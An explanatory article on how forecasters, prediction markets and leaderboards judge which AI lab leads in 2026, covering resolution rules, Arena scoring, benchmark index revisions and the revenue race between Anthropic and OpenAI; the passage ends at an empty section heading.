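# How forecasters predict which AI lab will lead and whether a smaller lab will overtake it

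## What is being forecast, and who forecasts it

Forecasts about AI labs predict which company will have the strongest model at the end of a given year, which will earn the most from its models, and whether a smaller or younger company will overtake the current leaders. The "frontier" is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached at a given time, and a frontier lab is a developer whose best model is at or near it. There is no agreed threshold for "near", so each forecasting question needs its own criterion. A challenger is a lab that trails the leaders in models, revenue or resources at the time of the forecast. A neolab is a recently founded AI company with large funding and well-known researchers that has not yet released a frontier model, such as Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started in 2025.

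*Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the number of frontier labs at "a handful". In late 2026, forecasters write mostly about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, somewhat less about Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and then about Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

### What a lab needs, and who cares

To get onto that list and stay there, a lab needs computing power, researchers, money and data. Computing power costs the most. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. It spent $433 million in 2023.

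Labs pay such bills with investors' capital and with revenue. They usually report annualized revenue, which is recent revenue, typically one month's, scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $5 billion in a month has annualized revenue of $60 billion, even if it earned far less over the previous twelve months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard of 26 November, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. He puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. Each company has therefore promised to spend roughly eleven times its annualized revenue, and the plan works only if revenue keeps growing fast.

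Forecasters cannot rank the labs by resources alone, though. In January 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch published *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, which ranked five labs on model quality, data, computing power, talent and the automation of research. Google came first for both data and computing power and Anthropic came last for both, yet the author thought Anthropic probably had the best model. He took this as "pretty strong evidence that data matters less than people think", but it is one forecaster's judgement.

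Investors follow the question because of the sums at stake. OpenAI's last private funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, and Parekh put the market value of Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, at about $1.2 trillion. Businesses that buy AI also have money at risk, though less of it. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that a wrong call can mean spending millions of dollars on a model that is out of date by the end of the quarter. Several companies told Axios that they avoid long commitments to any one model for this reason.

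Governments decide which companies to buy from, test and regulate, and they can't do that well if they focus on a company that no longer leads. Safety researchers care who leads because the leader's safety practices apply to the most capable model. Some also suspect that a lead could become permanent through automated AI research, in which AI systems do part of the work of building better ones. FutureSearch, whose staff helped write the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, expects automated AI research to determine which lab leads.

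### Who has led since late 2024

Most claims about who is ahead rest on a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score. Arena (formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena) shows users two anonymous answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. The resulting scores reflect people's taste as much as the models' ability. Other leaderboards combine many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this on a scale meant for comparing models over time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) builds its Intelligence Index from nine benchmarks and weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. The two kinds of leaderboard can rank the same model very differently. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third on the Artificial Analysis index and 36th on Arena in the same week of November.

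In late 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was the leading lab, and according to Axios it still looked unstoppable in the autumn of 2025. Then Google released Gemini 3. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) describes the releases that followed in quick succession. Anthropic regained the lead on some coding and agent tests with Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 soon afterwards. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from business customers, helped by the popularity of its coding tool, while OpenAI was narrowing the gap with GPT-5.5 and a coding tool of its own. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, shows Anthropic's models in the first four places on Arena's text leaderboard at the start of August. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later topped Epoch's index with 166 points, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's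 *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. After that, the leader on the Artificial Analysis index changed twice in three weeks. Claude Opus 5.5 led on 27 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 8 November, and Claude Fable 5.2 on 17 November, the date of Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

No lab was the undisputed leader at the start of December 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was first on Artificial Analysis' index with 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The same two models top Epoch's index, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Parekh has the two labs level on that index at about 174. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 expert tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, in results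 published on 26 November (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The end-of-November edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives a different order for Arena's text ranking, which is based on votes. In the week of 23 to 29 November, Google took the first three places, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the next six, with no OpenAI model in the top ten. The same edition has Anthropic first in Arena's separate rankings for web development and for agents.

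### The forecasters

Question platforms gather predictions from anyone who wants to take part. On Metaculus, users enter a probability or a date without staking money. The site combines the entries into a community forecast and scores each user once the answer is known. Manifold is a market where traders bet with play money.

Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money markets that run contracts on which company will have the top model on a certain day. A typical contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 60 cents corresponds roughly to a 60% chance.

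Research groups have more varied roles. Epoch AI mainly supplies measurements of revenue, funding, staff and computing power, from which its researchers and outsiders extrapolate. FutureSearch forecasts professionally and has published forecasts about the leading labs since mid-2024. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, puts structured questions to panels of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people who have predicted unusually well in the past.

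Individual analysts, mostly newsletter and blog writers, also make forecasts. They choose their own questions and are often the first to ask an interesting one, but no platform scores their forecasts.

The labs also make forecasts, at least internally, but these have not been the most accurate, even though the labs can see their own order books. According to Axios, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in the spring of 2026 that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users. Anthropic erred in the other direction, setting its 2026 revenue target too low.

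### Probabilities, dates and picks

Forecasters state their views as a probability, a date with a range around it, or just the name of a lab. The form they choose determines what a reader can check afterwards.

Some forecasts are probabilities. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%. No single result could have shown the 70% to be wrong, because even an outcome with a 23% chance, such as a win for Anthropic, happens nearly one time in four. But a reader can check the calibration of many such forecasts, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance should have happened.

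Probabilities also let us compare two forecasters on the same event. In August, Kalshi had a contract on which company would lead the coding ranking of LiveBench, a benchmark site, on 31 December 2026. Bids for Anthropic stood near 60 cents, implying a probability of about 60%, while a panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%, as 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported. The traders and the panel could see the same leaderboard, but they differed by about 25 points on Anthropic. After 31 December, we can check which gave the actual leader a higher probability, although one contract is weak evidence of who forecasts better in general.

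A date forecast usually consists of a median and an interval. The median is the date the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too early or too late. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the event comes before the interval starts and a 10% chance that it comes after the interval ends, or never. Suppose someone gives June 2027 as the median date for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic in annualized revenue, with an 80% interval from February 2027 to December 2029. If it happens in March 2028, the median was nine months too early, but the interval contained the correct date. Across many forecasts, about eight in ten such intervals should contain the correct date. Checking a date forecast requires waiting, because until the event happens, a critic can show only that the early part of the range was wrong.

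A forecast without an interval doesn't show how likely the forecaster thought other outcomes were. Axios reports that Anthropic's target was $30 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and that it got there eight months early. Outsiders can see that the target was too low and by how much, but they can't tell from the target alone whether the company had thought such growth fairly likely or close to impossible.

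A forecast that only names a winner is weaker still. FutureSearch's January article named Anthropic as "#1 overall in AI, broadly construed, at the end of 2026", with Google and OpenAI perhaps tied for second. The author published it in advance and gave reasons, which is more than many pundits do, and readers can test some of those reasons individually. But they can't tell from the pick whether he thought Anthropic's chance was 40% or 90%. "Broadly construed" also leaves open which leaderboard, if any, should decide whether he was right.

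### Three questions that people confuse

Some forecasters predict who will lead on a given date. Polymarket's contract for the end of December 2026, for example, resolves to the company whose model ranks highest on Arena at noon Eastern Time on 31 December, according to the contract text in Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. Barring a tie, only one company wins, so the probabilities for all companies should add up to 100%. The margin of victory and the rankings on other days don't affect the result. The choice of date can therefore change the answer. Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index on 27 October, Google led on 8 November, and Anthropic led again on 17 November.

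*Will a given challenger pass a given leader?* This question involves only two companies, and neither has to be first overall. In the last week of November, Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth on Arena's text leaderboard with 1512 points, above Anthropic's best model at 1507. Meta had therefore passed Anthropic by rank while still trailing Google, although Meta and Anthropic would be tied under IT之家's own rule because their margins of error overlap. Which company is the challenger can also depend on the measure. OpenAI is level with Anthropic on Epoch's index but is the challenger in revenue.

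The answer to "Will OpenAI pass Anthropic by the end of 2028?" is yes if OpenAI passes Anthropic even once by then, if only for a week. A later deadline can therefore only raise the probability, whereas a lab's chance of leading on a particular day may rise or fall if a later day is chosen.

*Will any new lab reach the frontier?* A new lab only has to come close to the best, not beat it. By the end of November, Thinking Machines had a small model in 28th place on Arena's web development ranking, with 1642 points against the leader's 1822, which is too far behind to count as close under most definitions. But the question covers every neolab. If there are ten, each with an independent 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A forecaster can therefore consistently think that each neolab is very unlikely to succeed and that it is still quite possible one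 of them will. The labs' chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since a funding shortage would hurt all ten, and shared risks like this lower the 26%.

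## How the wording of a question decides who is ahead

In late November 2026, a forecaster could name Google, Anthropic or OpenAI as the leading lab and cite a reputable public ranking for each. The answer to a forecasting question depends on its resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. Two questions with the same title can have very different rules. Manifold's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* relied on benchmark comparisons, including the Artificial Analysis index, and its few traders gave OpenAI a 51% chance and Google 21%. Polymarket's contract for the same month relied on Arena votes and resolved to Google.

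Most questions about models use one of four tests: the size of a lab's training runs, users' votes, an index of benchmark scores, or the judgement of informed people. Questions about revenue raise other difficulties, such as whether to count gross or net sales.

### Training compute

Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much computation went into a model, which is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, calls a lab "leading" if in the last two years it has carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. If the record is 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ is enough.

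This rule is generous. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), the compute behind frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. At that pace, it grows by a factor of 100 in about three years. A lab can therefore repeat the record run of three years ago, count as leading, and keep that status for two more years without training anything else.

Metaculus also defined its "Frontier Labs" by training compute. Manifold's question *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, which borrowed the definition, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the labs that qualified in April 2023. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would have qualified if they had used about ten times more training compute. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore have at least doubled the number of frontier labs.

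Forecasts of the number of frontier labs are hard to interpret for this reason. dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025*, and the users' estimate in late 2025 was six. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counts models instead of labs, and its median forecast is 14 to 16 models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run. The two forecasts are compatible because one lab can train several models.

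A compute test doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and in principle it covers models that a lab never releases. But it doesn't measure how good a model is. In FutureSearch's January ranking, xAI came second for computing power and fourth for model quality. Those ranks refer to whole fleets of chips, not single training runs, but they suggest that compute is a loose guide to quality. A lab may also cross a compute threshold sooner than people expect. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026* (PeterWildeford, 2023) asked about this in May 2023 and resolved Yes that September, although its deadline was the end of 2025.

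### User votes and Arena scores

Arena turns users' votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating competitors from the results of pairwise contests. It assigns each AI model one number for its strength and assumes that the chance of A's answer beating B's depends only on the difference between their numbers. The fitting procedure then searches for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. On Arena's scale the formula is:

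P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

If A leads B by 50 points, the exponent is −0.125, and 10 to that power is about 0.75. The probability that users prefer A's answer is then 1/1.75, or about 57%, so they would prefer B's in about 43 of every 100 decided votes.

The gaps at the top are usually smaller than that. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on 24 November with 1,539 points, and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1,528. An 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.6%. If these two models had been compared only with each other, it would take about 4,000 votes for that margin to reach twice its standard error. Meta's lead over Anthropic in the same week was five points, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.7%.

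Predicted win rates depend only on the differences between models' scores, so adding 100 points to every score would leave them unchanged. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) makes this point to explain why it can't compare raw scores directly. The answer to a question about when some lab will reach 1,600 points therefore depends partly on how Arena anchors its scale, which doesn't affect a question about the gap between two labs.

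Voters also tend to like long answers with headings, bold type and bulleted lists, whether or not the content is better. Arena corrects for this with style control, which adds the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model as separate variables, estimates how much each sways voters, and scores models on what remains. If a model leads by 20 points on the raw votes, and 25 points of its advantage come from longer answers, it trails by five with style control on. The correction is only statistical, and it can remove too much if the answers were longer because they contained more useful content.

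For the end of 2025, Polymarket offered both versions. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* reproduces the terms of a contract that used the leaderboard with style control on, checked at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Both big markets for December 2026 have style control "removed", a confusing phrase that means the correction is off, so length and formatting count.

Under the 2025 rules that Polymarket Explorer reproduces, if two companies tied for the top score, the one whose name came first alphabetically won, so Google would have beaten xAI. The current rules, which Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* sets out in part, use alphabetical order only if the unrounded scores are also tied, which should be very rare. The tie-breaking rules matter more now that the top of the Arena has become more crowded, as Raman and colleagues find.

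### Betting on a company or on a model

Polymarket's traders bet on a company, while Kalshi's bet on a named model. DeFi Rate compares the rules for December 2026:

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| What has to finish first | Any eligible model from the company | The named model |
| Time of check, 31 December | Noon Eastern Time | 10 a.m. Eastern Time |
| Main criterion | Arena's "Rank" column | Arena's "Rank (UB)" |
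| If models tie | Higher score, unrounded if necessary, then alphabetical order | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |

"Rank (UB)" accounts for the margin of error. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are better by a statistically clear margin, so several models can share first place. The model with the highest score always has rank 1, since no other model can be clearly better than it. Kalshi's tie-break then selects that model, so in practice the score alone decides who wins.

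The choice between company and model matters much more. Someone who buys Google on Polymarket wins if any Google model finishes first, whether that is Carbon, Argon or one released on 30 December, while someone who buys Carbon on Kalshi wins only if Carbon does. A bet on a model can therefore lose to its own maker's next release, which matters more the longer the contract has to run.

You also can't get a company's chance of finishing first by adding up Kalshi's prices for its models. If Google's Carbon model has a 60% chance of finishing first, its Argon model 15%, and its other models 10% between them, Google's chance is 85%. But if Kalshi lists only Carbon and Argon, their prices add up to 75%.

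Kalshi and Polymarket have already settled differently in the same month. According to DeFi Rate's table of results, every model that Kalshi listed lost in three of the 15 months from August 2025 to October 2026. In those three months, Polymarket paid out on Anthropic (July and September 2026) and Google (October 2026). In the other 12 months, Kalshi's winning model belonged to the company that won on Polymarket.

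### Benchmark indexes

Whoever chooses and weights the tests in a composite index has some influence over which lab comes first. Artificial Analysis revised its index several times in 2026. GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, made up 20% of the score in the June version and 10% in version 4.3.

The revisions of early September show how much this can matter in a close race. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of its index, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Five days later, the two models were tied at 53 in version 4.3, which replaced one test and made another, Terminal-Bench, harder. Astra did well on both the replacement test and the harder Terminal-Bench. The revision probably explains most of the change in the ranking, since the models were the same and less than a week had passed.

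Even the tie depends on the weight given to each test. Astra scores 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scores 52.0% on Terminal-Bench, which makes up a tenth of the index. Doubling its weight, at the expense of tests on which the two models are level, would put Astra about 0.7 points ahead. Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, which combines tests differently.

Revisions to an index can also make a question about a fixed score ambiguous. According to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, debuted at 41 on the Artificial Analysis index but would score about 25 on the current version. If someone had asked in the summer whether a neolab would reach 40 by the end of the year, the answer could have depended on which version they meant. A question writer can avoid this problem by naming the version or asking about rank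 instead.

Most indexes also leave out price. Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53, but an average task in the index cost $7.63 with Fable 5.1 and $3.26 with Astra. Many customers would consider Astra better because it is cheaper.

### Judged standards

Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, deliberately has no product, so it would fail any test based on a leaderboard however good its research was. When FutureSearch forecast when six neolabs would reach the frontier, it used different tests for labs that release models and labs that don't. A lab that releases models needs a place in the top five of a recognised index, while one that doesn't can qualify if credible reporting and independent experts establish that its model is frontier-class. FutureSearch cites Anthropic's Mythos as a precedent, because outsiders learned how capable it was from leaks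 and expert assessments while it was still unreleased.

The top-five half of the rule is stricter than it sounds because FutureSearch applies it to models, and one lab can take several of the five places. In version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic had three of the top five, OpenAI one and Meta one. Google had none, and Artificial Analysis had ranked it seventh among labs on 4 September. By this standard Google had no frontier model in early September, though two months later it had the best one in the world. This is less of a problem for FutureSearch's own forecasts, which predict when a new lab will *first* qualify. But a newcomer still has to beat every version of every leading model that the index lists separately.

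Other question writers rely on reputation. Manifold's *Will xAI AI be a Major AI Lab by 2025* depended on whether people would commonly see xAI as in the same tier as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Its author called the question "inherently subjective" and listed considerations such as funding, technical breakthroughs and whether xAI's chief executive attended meetings with world leaders. The author also promised not to trade in it. That removed one conflict of interest, but traders still had to guess how the author would weigh a large funding round against a mediocre model.

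*AI safety forecasting questions* suggests leaving such decisions to a "resolution council", a group that agrees in advance to judge the outcome. This is probably better than relying on one person, but forecasters then have to predict the council's opinion as well as what happens, and the more famous a lab is, the more likely they are to confuse its fame with its ability.

### When the tests disagree

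Google was seventh on the Artificial Analysis index on 4 September 2026, and by 13 October Polymarket's traders favoured it to rank first on the Arena that month, as 商傳媒 reported. The two tests may have disagreed about Google, but these facts don't prove it, because they are more than five weeks apart and the leading labs were releasing models every few weeks.

The end of October gives a fairer comparison. Anthropic led the index on 27 October, and four days later Polymarket's October contract paid out on Google. The two agreed while Google briefly led the index, then disagreed again when Anthropic regained first place there on 17 November. A week later Google still led the Arena, and DeFi Rate put Google's chance of winning Polymarket's November contract at 97.25% and Anthropic's at 1.45%.

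The traders were predicting what Arena's voters would prefer, rather than ignoring the index, and the two tests favour different strengths. Raman and colleagues compared developers' Arena scores across eight categories, after adjusting for each developer's overall strength. Google's and Meta's models were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak at coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fell into a different group. Half of the index's weight is on coding and science, so anyone who had read both sets of rules could have expected Google to do better on the Arena than on the index.

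So a forecaster in late November could, without contradiction, give Google a 97% chance of leading the Arena at the end of the month and a much lower chance of leading the index on the same day. Someone who saw only the headline "best AI model" would think one of those numbers had to be wrong.

### Gaming the leaderboards

Once a ranking affects sales and investment, labs have a reason to improve their rank without improving their models. Raman and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate leaderboards by rigging votes and strategically choosing which models to enter. Hiding the models' names only partly prevents vote rigging, because someone who recognises a model's writing style can vote for it every time.

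Strategic entry works even if every vote is honest. Suppose a lab privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the one with the highest score. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of five points, the published score will be nearly eight points too high on average. That is more than Meta's lead over Anthropic in late November. More votes would shrink the error, but a contract that settles soon after the release might settle while the score is still inflated.

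Benchmark indexes have a different weakness, because a lab can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and its model will then score better on the test than on similar work elsewhere. Artificial Analysis has responded by giving more weight to tests with private questions or answers, raising their share of its index from 20% to 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3. This is evidence that the company takes gaming seriously, but not of how much gaming there had been. Even with private questions, a lab can train hard on the kind of task in the index while neglecting everything else.

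### Models the public can't see

Public tests rank only the models that labs have chosen to show, which may not be their best. The clearest case is Mythos, which Anthropic had before any public leaderboard could rank it. A model that does appear on a leaderboard may still be unavailable to customers. In mid-June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score on GDPval-AA, but Artificial Analysis noted that it was not available.

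Whether a question asks about internal or released models matters most if labs wait different lengths of time before release. Suppose two labs both improve by ten points a month on some index. Lab A's best internal model would score 180 and Lab B's 150, but A releases its models after six months and B after one. The public sees A at 120 and B at 140, so B appears to be ahead. A forecaster who extrapolates from public scores will get the order of the internal models wrong for as long as the delays stay the same.

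*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes such a delay in a mathematical model of two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, which its rival sees only after a fixed lag. If one firm secretly speeds up, its hidden lead grows until the lag has passed. With a six-month lag and a rival working at half speed, a firm at full speed can gain the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before the rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh use the model to study whether firms can agree to slow down. It doesn't estimate how long real delays are.

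A compute test could detect a hidden model, but only if the lab discloses the training run or outsiders estimate its compute. FutureSearch's judged standard can count such a model as soon as credible reports appear. The resolution date then depends on when somebody leaks, which may be months after the lab reached the frontier.

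## Extrapolating revenue to find when a smaller lab overtakes

Revenue is easier to extrapolate than capability because dollars remain a consistent measure even when leaderboards are revised. It is also the clearest test of whether anyone can predict when one lab will overtake another. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion, less than half of OpenAI's, but it was growing much faster.

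In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's revenue could pass its larger rival's within a year, calling this "maybe even the most likely world" (Fortune, 2026). Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated a date for the crossover.

### Two trend lines

Epoch AI began each company's series on the date it first reported $1 billion in annualized revenue, and took the later figures from company statements and press reports. It then fitted an exponential trend to each series, which assumes that revenue multiplies by the same factor every year. That factor was 3.4 for OpenAI (90% interval 3.3 to 3.6) and 10 for Anthropic (8 to 12). The two trends cross in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the date from February 2026 to April 2027.

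Both lines fitted the past data very well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a line accounts for) of 0.99 for OpenAI and 0.98 for Anthropic. The close fit is limited evidence of a lasting trend, because almost any series that grows about tenfold in a year will lie close to some steep line, and Anthropic's series was only about a year long. Anthropic's accounts, which came out months later, do suggest that revenue was already growing at about this pace before the series began. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, which is ninefold and then twelvefold growth.

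There was some evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed, though. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to Anthropic's revenue that could change once, the best fit put the change in July 2025, with growth of only sevenfold a year afterwards. The odds were about 7 to 1 in favour of this trend over one with no change, under a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. Extrapolating the slower growth moved the crossover to December 2026.

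The companies themselves were more cautious still. According to press reports, OpenAI was budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold growth or less. Epoch AI called extrapolating recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues" in its newsletter, but noted that even the companies' plans implied a crossover in 2026 or 2027.

### The crossover formula

Call the leader's revenue today R1 and the follower's R2, and let g1 and g2 be the factors by which they grow in a year. After t years the leader earns R1 × g1^t and the follower earns R2 × g2^t. The follower catches up when the two are equal:

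R1 × g1^t = R2 × g2^t

Dividing both sides by R2 × g1^t gives R1/R2 = (g2/g1)^t. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives:

t = ln(R1/R2) / ln(g2/g1)

Suppose OpenAI had revenue of $20 billion and Anthropic $10 billion on 1 January 2026, rounded from the real figures. The numerator is ln 2, or 0.69. Epoch AI's main growth rates are 10 times a year for Anthropic and 3.4 for OpenAI, so the denominator is ln(10/3.4), or 1.08. That makes t 0.64 years, so Anthropic catches up in late August, when each company has about $44 billion. If Anthropic instead grows sevenfold a year, t is 0.96 years and it catches up in mid-December. At the growth the companies planned, 4 times a year for Anthropic and 2.2 for OpenAI, t is 1.16 years and it catches up at the end of February 2027.

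The formula depends only on ratios, so if both companies' growth factors halve, to 5 and 1.7, the lines still meet in late August. The overtaking comes later only if the follower's growth factor falls by a larger proportion than the leader's, which doesn't follow from the fact that fast growth usually slows.

The crossover date is also very sensitive to the growth estimates when the two labs grow at similar rates. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter expected Anthropic to grow three- to fivefold in 2026 and thought it "will be lucky to reach parity with OpenAI by the end of the year". If OpenAI grows 3.4-fold a year, Anthropic would overtake it in late 2027 by growing fivefold a year, but would never catch up by growing threefold.

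Even rounding the starting revenue changes the forecast. The two labs had about $30 billion in revenue between them at the start of the year, and if Anthropic's share was $9 billion instead of $10 billion, the main forecast for when it overtakes moves from late August to mid-October.

### What happened

Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue by April 2026, according to the figures the two companies reported. SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue While Spending 4x Less* put Anthropic at $30 billion and OpenAI at $24 billion, which is twelve times the $2 billion a month that OpenAI had confirmed. Anthropic's lead came about four months before Epoch AI's central date and eight months before the date from the slower trend. Amodei's prediction was also correct, eight months before its deadline.

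The gap had widened by the end of July, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion and OpenAI's had reached $40 billion, according to Axios (*Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*). The table compares these figures with the three projections, which all start from $10 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for OpenAI on 1 January.

| Yearly growth, OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI, end of July | Anthropic, end of July | Crossover |
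|---|---|---|---|
| Main trends: 3.4× and 10× | $41 billion | $38 billion | Late August 2026 |
| Slower Anthropic trend: 3.4× and 7× | $41 billion | $31 billion | Mid-December 2026 |
| Companies' plans: 2.2× and 4× | $32 billion | $22 billion | End of February 2027 |
| Reported figures | $40 billion | $65 billion | By April 2026 |

OpenAI's revenue was almost exactly on trend at the end of July. It had doubled in seven months, a rate of 3.3-fold a year. In the spring, it had been $24 billion, about $3 billion below trend. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes a rebound after a period of slower growth.

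Anthropic's revenue was about 70% above its trend. It had grown at a rate of roughly 25-fold a year. Twelvefold growth, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would have taken it to only $42 billion. The forecast therefore got the date wrong almost entirely because it underestimated Anthropic's growth.

The more cautious projections, which assumed the July 2025 slowdown would last or relied on the companies' own forecasts, were less accurate than extrapolating the revenue trend. This is one case, so it doesn't show that caution is a mistake in general.

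### Gross and net revenue

OpenAI disputed that Anthropic had passed it. Both labs sell some of their AI through cloud companies, but they count those sales differently. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross reporting. OpenAI uses net reporting for certain partner sales, recording only the share it keeps. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says that Anthropic's gross figures include sales through Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

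Accountants choose between the methods by asking which company is the principal in the sale, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. Accounting professor Francine McKenna says in Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

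In April the choice of method could decide who was ahead. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo on 13 April that Anthropic's $30 billion was about $8 billion too high, as remio reports. Subtracting that leaves $22 billion, which is less than OpenAI's $24 billion. But a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its figure by only 6–10%, which would have left it at $27 billion or more in April and still ahead. Both estimates come from people with an interest in the answer. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, was unimpressed by either company and described "an ARR accounting arms race" ahead of their stock market listings, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. (ARR is another name for annualized revenue.)

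By July the dispute no longer affected which lab was ahead. Dresser's $8 billion was 27% of Anthropic's April figure. Deducting the same share from its July figure of $65 billion leaves about $48 billion, still well ahead of $40 billion. Erasing the lead would take a deduction of about 38% (1 − 40/65).

Recorded revenue supports the same conclusion without annualizing. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion was nearly 50% higher than its second-quarter revenue, which puts the second quarter at about $6.7 billion. Anthropic recorded $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Even if that figure is reduced by 27% to reflect OpenAI's view of the accounting, it is still $8.4 billion, so Anthropic was probably ahead by then.

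Converting OpenAI's figure to Anthropic's method is harder. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that the company's own figure was $50 billion. The larger number was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales as Anthropic would, for investors who wanted a direct comparison. Parekh's November scoreboard also puts OpenAI at about $70 billion.

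The two companies were almost level on gross figures at the end of September, at about $71 billion and $70 billion. Anthropic led by at least $14 billion on net figures if the 6–10% estimate is right. Both comparisons can be correct only if partners keep about 29% of OpenAI's sales, a far larger share than they keep of Anthropic's. 董, in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says investors who tried to convert between gross and net figures decided they lacked the information to do it accurately.

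Mixing the methods can ruin an extrapolation. OpenAI grew by 25% in two months by its own method, but someone who added $70 billion as the next point in a series that stood at $40 billion in late July would have calculated 75% growth and might have expected OpenAI to retake the lead within weeks.

### Annualized revenue against a year's revenue

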